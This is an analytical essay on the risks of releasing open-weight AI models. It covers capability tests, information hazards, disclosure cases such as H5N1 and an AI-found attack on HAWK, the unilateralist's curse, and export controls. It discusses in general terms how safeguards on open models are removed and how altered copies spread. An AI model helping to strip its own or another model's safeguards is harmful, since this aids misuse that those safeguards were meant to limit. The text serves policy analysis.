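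The cuts may have had a limited effect partly because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the company started from a model that had already finished pretraining, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work than knowledge of viruses is. A model that is good at finding and fixing errors in code has most of the skills it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot was trying to make this one better at coding. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an unsolved problem for filtering.

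Moonshot's scores compare two versions as the company trained them. To find out whether the 9.5-point reduction would last, someone would have to train the released version further and test it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What a test can establish about later tools

Even a thorough test before release gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's own staff, with good tools and a large budget, could not make gpt-oss reach High capability, but this does not rule out someone doing so in 2027.

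In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed for general reasons. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Better software around the model might partly correct these weaknesses, for instance by keeping track of progress and dividing the work among several copies. Such software cannot draw out biological facts that a filtered model never learned, but it can look them up.

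Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and the most dangerous version its developer can produce scores 65. If new tools and training methods add 6 points a year, the model reaches the danger level after two and a half years. A provider that hosts the model can repeat the test every few months and restrict access as the score approaches 80. A developer that publishes the weights can't restrict access later, so the margin at release has to cover every improvement anyone will make while the model is still worth using.

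That period may be short. By the time better tools make an old model dangerous, newer open models may be more dangerous still, in which case the old one adds little. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can shorten the period by taking a faulty model down and offering a safer replacement. But a safer replacement only attracts people who want a safe model. And if developers stopped publishing dangerous capabilities, an old model with those capabilities might remain the best one available to criminals for years.

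Tests also cover only the dangers that developers choose to look for. OpenAI tried to maximise gpt-oss's abilities in biology and hacking, but not in AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks. It thought the model was far below the danger level there and that a little extra training would not change that. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but OpenAI could have corrected the judgment later if it had hosted the model instead of releasing the weights.

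Developers can still make the lower bound more informative. The UK AI Security Institute regards two precautions as most important: curating the training data and full-access audits, in which testers can alter the model as an attacker would. A developer could also ask a second team to repeat the attempt with different methods. If one team reaches 65 and another reaches 78, the first result understated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues expect the test to become harder to pass. They think that if progress continues, even small open models may reach High capability, and that safe release would then require new technical methods and better defences in society.

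### Why removable safeguards still help

Safeguards that an expert can remove in an afternoon may still prevent much harm, because most users never try to remove them. The UK AI Security Institute says the separate filters that some developers publish with their models protect people from accidental harm, hinder unsophisticated misusers, and give other companies a safeguard to build into their products. A small firm that makes a homework assistant from an open model probably has no safety team, so its customers get whatever protection came with the model.

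Hugging Face hosts altered versions of models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss counted by Özcan and colleagues. Someone who wants to misuse a model therefore needs to know only where to look, not how to remove a safeguard. Having to find an altered version may still be enough to stop a person acting on impulse. Platforms could make these versions harder to find, and researchers are developing ways to recognise which model an altered copy came from. Some effort is enough to evade these methods, so they too would work mainly against people who do not try very hard.

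How useful default refusals are depends on how many people it takes to do the harm. If they put off nine in ten people who would otherwise use a model to write threatening messages, they spare many victims. But if ten people want to start a pandemic and refusals put off nine, the tenth can still do it. A developer publishing a model that might help with such an attack therefore has to judge it by what the tenth person could do with it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

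## Publishing or withholding research findings

Anyone who understands a research finding can use it, because a finding can't be trained to refuse dangerous requests as a model can. Researchers can publish part of what they know, such as a result without the method, an option that publishers of weights mostly lack. They have less control over timing, because another team may soon make the same discovery. Announcing success can also reveal a lot, since others then know that the problem has a solution.

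### Data, ideas and attention

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a skilled person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary who hears experts worrying about one of them has less searching to do.

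A researcher who removes the data from a paper still leaves the idea in it. Suppose five teams each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If someone announces a solution without explaining it, and knowing that the problem can be solved raises each team's chance to 40%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 92%. Announcing a new AI model also encourages rivals, but they still have to pay to train their own.

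Attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. He also warned that secrecy "breeds corruption" among the people who keep the secrets. He listed the kinds of harm without estimating how common or serious they are, so a researcher needs some other way to decide whether to publish a particular result.

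### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. Attackers gain most when they are capable enough to apply the finding but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

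Who benefits depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps strong teams that had almost reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, since a strong team could write its own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A researcher can therefore share an insight with other experts and withhold the code, though somebody may later write and publish it.

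Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them, they can use it, and publishing it leads to a working defence that people will adopt at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws meet these standards well. The maker can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because attackers may well find it themselves. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding it each month. If a researcher warns the maker privately and the repair takes three months, there is a 14% chance that attackers find the flaw first. If the researcher tells nobody and the flaw stays in place, that chance reaches 95% after five years. Publishing on the first day would give attackers the flaw for the whole three months. Security researchers therefore have good reason to warn the maker first and publish later.

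AI researchers borrowed this practice and its language. OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws are shorter, often only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison misleads people, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Researchers could warn the public, but people might then distrust genuine calls. A detector might require surveillance of everybody's calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade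 it.

Some physical weaknesses are just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and building owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Knowledge of uranium enrichment is an even clearer example, since the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build better protection against a nuclear bomb.

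Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only effects on security, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its value to medicine, industry or public oversight of AI companies. They were also writing when the main worry was fake text and speech. AI systems now find large numbers of software flaws, and the disclosure practices of computer security apply fairly well to those. Whether somebody can repair the weakness, and how fast the repair would spread, matters more than whether the finding involves AI.

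They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This stops several developers from each using the others to justify publishing, but it asks a lot of a lone researcher, who may give up credit for a discovery without preventing anything. A journal or funder can apply the rule more effectively because it influences many researchers at once.

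### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced this decision in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough substitute for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier's team submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

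In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not compel the journals, but they held the papers while officials looked for a way to get the details to scientists who needed them. Omitting the details would have reduced the data hazard, but the board could do little about the idea hazard because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September.

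Officials never found a practical way to give the details to some scientists and keep them from everyone else. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu experts, who preferred publishing the full papers after a delay to publishing shortened ones quickly. The American board reviewed revised versions in late March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air had not died of them, and the board had also heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains in birds. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

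The board could change its mind in March only because the journals had waited. If they had published in December, a later vote to withhold would have achieved nothing. The delay also gave the US government time to announce new rules for overseeing such research, and flu scientists paused their experiments for about a year. But people monitoring bird flu had to wait about half a year for the full results.

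The six members who still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper could not have the decision reversed after June, even if they were right. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions do not settle who was right. The answer depends on whether better monitoring would prevent more harm than the methods might enable, and the board's experts disagreed about that after reading the same manuscript.

### HAWK, July 2026

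Publication was easier to justify for HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was not yet in use. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, and in May 2026 NIST kept it among the nine candidates in the third round of a competition for new standards.

Two Dutch cryptographers had already published a large part of the attack. In *HAWK*, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics could halve its security, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so this would make the scheme far easier to break. They did not have a symmetry that would do this to HAWK, but their paper described what kind to look for.

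Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a faster way to recover secret keys in the cryptographic scheme HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the proof. For HAWK-512, one of the two sizes meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but this is still far more than anyone could carry out.

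Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of its findings to US government and industry partners, and published them on 28 July. The designers, who by then had known about it for weeks, withdrew HAWK the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

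Keeping the attack secret might not have worked for long. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, who counted three or four earlier attacks that "came very close". It adds that a person reached similar results later in the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments, provides stronger evidence of independent discovery. It reports that another researcher had used GPT-5.6 to develop a weaker attack by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

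The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had combined well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. Such findings are hard to keep secret, because anyone with a similar model and the same published papers can look for them.

The HAWK case is still a poor guide to handling an attack on a scheme that banks and phones already rely on. Withdrawing a candidate removes the danger completely, but replacing a standard in use could take years, and an attacker could use the published method throughout. Private notice would also be riskier, because a government that received an early copy of the method might use it to break into other countries' systems before anyone could repair them. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need a plan for attacks on systems in use, and wants governments,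 universities and industry to help make one.

### Between full publication and silence

Researchers can combine several measures that stop short of full publication.

| Measure | Where it works best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Somebody can use the time to prepare a defence | Another team publishes, or an attacker makes the same discovery |
| Leaving out details | The method is hard to work out from the result | The result guides skilled attackers, and reviewers have less to check |
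| Private notice | A few known people can repair the weakness | Nobody is in a position to repair it, or a recipient exploits it |
| Sharing with vetted researchers | Defenders need the details to do their work | Nobody runs the vetting, or a recipient leaks the details |

A delay in publication needs an end date and something useful for people to do before then. A software maker given 90 days' notice of a flaw can write a fix, and defenders given exclusive early access to a new model can use that time to prepare. If researchers had kept voice imitation secret for 90 days, nobody could have used the time to change how people recognise each other.

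Omitting details can make a finding harder to misuse while still letting outsiders check it. Anthropic's published code attacks only HAWK-256, a small practice version of the HAWK signature scheme that the designers had offered as a target, and rejects the larger sizes. The attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a powerful server, so anyone with such a machine can confirm that the method works. The limit protected nobody here, because Anthropic had published the full method and the larger sizes were still impractical to break. For a scheme in use, a researcher could release a similar demonstration and withhold the rest.

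Many findings cannot be tested on a small practice version. Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method. The attack needs far too much computing for anyone to run in full, and two of the company's researchers spent nearly a month checking it. If Anthropic had left out part of the argument, outsiders could hardly have checked it.

Private notice works best when only a few people have to act. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies may be the defenders most likely to discover a weakness themselves, so publication may tell them little they don't already know. A private warning would tell them anything they had missed without informing attackers.

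Microsoft researchers made vetted sharing work for a biology paper, which officials had earlier failed to do for H5N1 research. The researchers had found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they told the suppliers and the software's makers and helped them prepare a fix. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began. Readers who want the sensitive data or code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who they are and why they want it.

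Here, unlike with the H5N1 papers, an organisation was ready to handle applications, and a fairly small number of companies could install the repair. The repaired software still missed about 3% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to work, so the details remained sensitive after publication. The repair did not protect suppliers that do not screen their orders.

### Google DeepMind's publication delays

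Companies may also delay research to protect their profits, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the reasons apart. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

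A six-month delay could serve safety if DeepMind used it to warn people or fix something. But the label "strategic" suggests a commercial purpose, and so do some of the papers that researchers said the company held back. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work that made Google's own models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Customers and regulators need both kinds. Suppressing unflattering results leaves people less able to protect themselves, even if the company cites safety as the reason.

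In one disputed case, DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act against a competitor. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* also reports the company's position that it publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company time to fix the flaw. These accounts would be easier to reconcile if DeepMind published the dates when it warned OpenAI, when the flaw was fixed and when it cleared the paper, because a delay for safety should end soon after the fix.

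Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left DeepMind, wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years and that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. Fortune (2026) later reported figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have made the company less attractive. They may be right, but the figures show only that the ratio fell while the rules tightened, and 14% of those who left went to OpenAI, which has also become more secretive about how it builds its models. If strict rules do drive researchers away, a lab may lose control of its ideas anyway, because people take what they know to their next employer.

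### Nondisclosure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, adopted a much broader policy in November 2018. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the policy, under which most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety.

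Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the change in a post about MIRI's new research. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and direct. If it succeeded, other people might use the same ideas to build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. MIRI also wanted its staff to explore ideas without first asking whether each one was safe to share, and to spend less time writing papers.

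The irreversibility of publication gives some support to withholding research by default, since MIRI thought that publishing some results might contribute to a catastrophe. Withholding by default also helps when nobody has time to assess every note and half-finished proof. If researchers publish unless somebody objects, a dangerous idea can get out because everyone was too busy to review it.

Researchers often learn what a finding is good for, or what is wrong with it, when outsiders read it. A group that keeps its work private therefore misses much of the information that might persuade it to publish.

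Soares's post contains a good argument against the policy. He described MIRI's main aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense, and stressed that one person can pass this understanding to another. His example was Michael Faraday, who had sound intuitions about electromagnetism that he could not express precisely. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and turned the intuitions into mathematics that others could build on. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private by default, Maxwell would have had much less to work with.

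Secrecy also leads people to repeat each other's work. Anthropic had a strong attack on HAWK by June 2026, but the researcher who used GPT-5.6 was still drafting a weaker one in mid-July. A second route can reveal something new, so the effort was not entirely wasted. But in a small field like AI safety, it would be a serious loss if a few people spent a year on an idea that MIRI had already abandoned. MIRI could avoid some of this by publishing short notes on failed approaches, which are less likely to help anyone build a dangerous system.

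MIRI's experiment has produced little evidence about the effects of such a policy, though Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that it would at least do that. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun under the policy had largely failed, and it later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with this, since the problems were very hard. But outsiders saw too little of the work to judge whether they could have spotted the trouble sooner, or whether any of the work was dangerous enough to need protection.

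Cryptographers have better evidence of what outside critics can catch. On 25 June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described an attack that would have been far more damaging to HAWK than Anthropic's. Its running time would have grown only moderately with key size if four mathematical assumptions held, which the researchers said they had not tested.

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes a two-day attempt to build the attack using two commercial AI models. At a very small size it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts, and at twice that size in none of 51. The second result means little by itself, because even at the earlier success rate, 51 attempts would all fail about 70% of the time. More importantly, a quantity that largely determines how many attempts the attack needs had grown about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption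 and published the analysis on 5 July, ten days after the original paper. Cong Ling, one of that paper's authors, later accepted that the assumption was wrong.

A similar correction followed in August, when Daniel Simon announced a quantum algorithm that would have threatened the mathematics behind several new encryption standards. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August three other researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work, even with a better analysis. If a secretive institute had made either mistake, it might have withheld the result for years as too dangerous to share, and perhaps advised governments to abandon sound encryption.

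MIRI's more abstract ideas would have been harder to test, and fewer outsiders could have judged them. A secretive group can still show its most important results to a few independent experts, who might catch an error of this kind without making the work public, but it has to guess who those experts should be. Nelson and colleagues published, and Saarinen, whom they had not chosen as a reviewer, found the mistake. The check also depended on help from capable models, and Anthropic's December rule on encryption work may prevent Claude from giving the next outsider that help.

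## Who should decide, and what law can still control

A developer or researcher usually decides alone whether to publish. If several of them have the same finding, or could release similar models, the one most inclined to publish in effect decides for everyone. A government can make the decision instead, but it has far more power before publication than afterwards.

### The unilateralist's curse

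*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

In their model, everyone wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm. Each person estimates its value, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of *N* labs has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it would be good. The chance that at least one lab publishes is:

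1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65%. With 20 labs it is 88%. Even if every lab means well and their estimates are right on average, the most optimistic lab determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The 65% figure assumes that the labs make their mistakes independently. Labs that use the same tests and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes, and if they always agreed, the chance would stay at 10%. The risk is probably between these two figures, although the model also leaves out profit, which gives some labs another reason to favor publishing.

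The curse is milder when people can undo the step, though they may do so only after some harm and at some expense. Suppose the ten labs host their models instead of publishing the weights, and each has a 90% chance of catching and reversing its own mistake. The chance that at least one lab makes a lasting mistake falls from 65% to about 10%.

The risk also grows over time, because a lab that withholds a model one year can still publish it the next, and publication cannot be undone. If all ten labs decided again each year, independently, the chance that at least one had published would reach 88% after two years. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to his Australian estate in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but their restraint made no difference once his rabbits had spread.

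### Sharing the decision

Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to act alone less often, and suggest several ways to achieve this. Labs could share their evidence and reasoning, although if a finding is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all. A lab could also ask what it would think if every other lab had decided against publishing, since its own decision makes a difference only in that case. This should lead it to require a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, where estimates are typically off by 1, a lab on its own should publish if it expects a benefit above 0. If two labs could publish, each should require 0.54, and if four could, each should require 1.

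Labs could also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, a vote or a person they have chosen. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, points out that sensible, well-meaning people would not simply follow their own impressions, because they would take the others' silence as a warning. But if they all stayed silent for that reason, the silence would reveal nothing about what anyone thought. The post finds a stable outcome in which people with a favourable impression publish only some of the time, at random. For 15 researchers whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, and who consider both kinds of mistake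 equally bad, that probability works out at about 15%. The method they use makes a large difference:

| How the 15 researchers decide | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of missing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost 0 |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting works this well only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a release would do good, but each of ten labs has only a 40% chance of recognising this, perhaps because most of them sell hosted models and would rather not compete with a free one. The chance of release is 99% if any lab may publish alone, but 17% if six have to agree.

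Giving every lab a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, making good releases more likely to be blocked by mistake. If each of ten labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good release, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

Who gets a vote also matters. A vote among labs able to publish a dangerous model would leave out any lab that had thought the model too dangerous to build, as well as the people the model might harm or help.

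*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that much progress came from those who resisted it, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour such people, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them.

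Some of these decisions were easier to reverse than others. Hospitals could have stopped washing hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, but Australia could not get rid of its rabbits. Because a developer can shut down a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, it has reason to seek wider agreement before publishing weights than before hosting a model. This rule is incomplete, because Ellsberg could not have taken back his leak either, and many people are glad that he did not wait for permission.

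### Rules that act before publication

A national law can settle disagreements between labs in one country about what to release. But if countries have different laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, since people everywhere can download whatever the most permissive country allows labs to release.

In its 2024 report, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the US government to monitor the risks and prepare to intervene. The report's *Policy Approaches* chapter says this would require test results from developers and independent auditors, and officials who understood them. That would be expensive, and small companies might struggle with the reporting. But restrictions could drive researchers and investment abroad, and a badly chosen threshold for which models to restrict would miss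 known harms. People were already making sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, with models much smaller than the ones NTIA had to study.

Monitoring resembles a lab's decision to wait and learn, except that other people keep publishing while the government waits. Whatever officials learn, they can restrict only the next model. Monitoring works if danger grows gradually, so that minor harm from one model warns officials about its successor, but it would work badly if the first seriously dangerous open model were much more dangerous than those before it. The Trump administration has since revoked the executive order that commissioned the report, but the government still does some of this monitoring. For example, CAISI helped test Kimi K3.

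In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule covering model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that sending covered weights to any other country would have required a licence. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted weights that were already published. The department thought the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so improvements in the best open model would have freed more closed models from control.

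A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them. The department abandoned the rule that May. Its next attempt to control a model through export law was the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. That order concerned hosted access, the easiest form of release to reverse.

China's draft controls of October 2026 are nearly the opposite. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they list 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of those models through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. A new open release could therefore still need approval before publication, the last point at which a refusal would achieve much. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's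 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft fits the difference between hosting and publishing better than the American rules did. Beijing's motive may be more to keep a technological lead than to improve safety, although the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the draft in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Moonshot was still able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

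Beijing had considered going further. CNAS (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing, so it must have found the risks of models like Kimi K3 acceptable. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might change that judgment, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people.

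The EU's AI Act regulates open models without requiring permission to publish them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, more than the EU threshold but less than the American one. The Act excuses developers of most open models from some paperwork, but not developers of models that pose systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

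These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. Testing is most useful before publication, when a bad result can still stop the release. Some of the other duties fit open weights poorly, because a publisher cannot see most incidents and protecting a model from theft has little point once anyone can download it. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A company that hosts its own model could comply fully, but one that has published the weights could do little more than Microsoft did with WizardLM-2.

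### What governments can reach after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The main places where a government might try to apply them are hosting sites, cloud providers, chip suppliers and users.

Ordering a hosting site like Hugging Face to remove a model would make the model harder to find, though others could repost it. Sites can do more by checking files for malicious code and showing where a model came from, which helps honest users such as hospitals avoid versions that somebody has tampered with.

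Cloud providers are a better target for regulation of the largest models, because few people own the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A cloud company can close a spammer's account even though it can't delete the spammer's copy of the weights. But smaller models can run without a cloud provider, and a provider that inspected every customer's work would remove the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to choose open weights.

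Liability can be so strict that it amounts to a ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. No host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so most would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. An earlier plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models never took effect.

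Chip controls mostly affect models that don't exist yet. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers in November 2026 to limit China's ability to train its best models. That may delay a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it does nothing about copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. It could also encourage companies to publish their weights. Webster notes that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training new models, and a company that publishes its weights can leave users to find their own chips.

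Governments can also act against users. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's launch in July revived efforts to restrict Chinese open models. Officials had previously considered an advisory discouraging companies from using them, and adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved such a listing but the administration had delayed it to avoid friction with Beijing.

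In late July, Uren (2026) thought some listings of Chinese labs seemed certain (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). But *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House was also defending open models in general, while accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. By mid-October, the White House had listed no Chinese lab over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that relies on bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

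A broad ban would be hard to enforce because companies can run downloaded weights on their own machines, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. Large companies would mostly obey it, since they have lawyers and a lot to lose, but a criminal already planning to break into a bank would not. The ban would therefore mainly restrict defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate their break-in. A purchasing ban is more modest, but it does keep certain models off government computers, as intended.

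### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website-building software Drupal, thinks governments should rarely block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, he argues that rules should apply to each party at the point where it can prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for testing, and hosting sites would be responsible for file integrity. Companies that build products would be responsible for what their AI agents may do without approval, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers must meet vehicle standards, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their licences.

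He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would the release make mass-casualty or similarly catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger?

The layered rules would prevent many accidents. For example, a company that makes its AI agent ask before deleting a database removes a danger without restricting anyone's access to weights. The rules would do much less to stop someone who downloads a model to do harm, because the same person builds the product, sets its permissions and uses it. Punishment afterwards may deter a fraudster, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants to start a pandemic. Buytaert accepts that if a model could help such a person, its release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful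 control over it.

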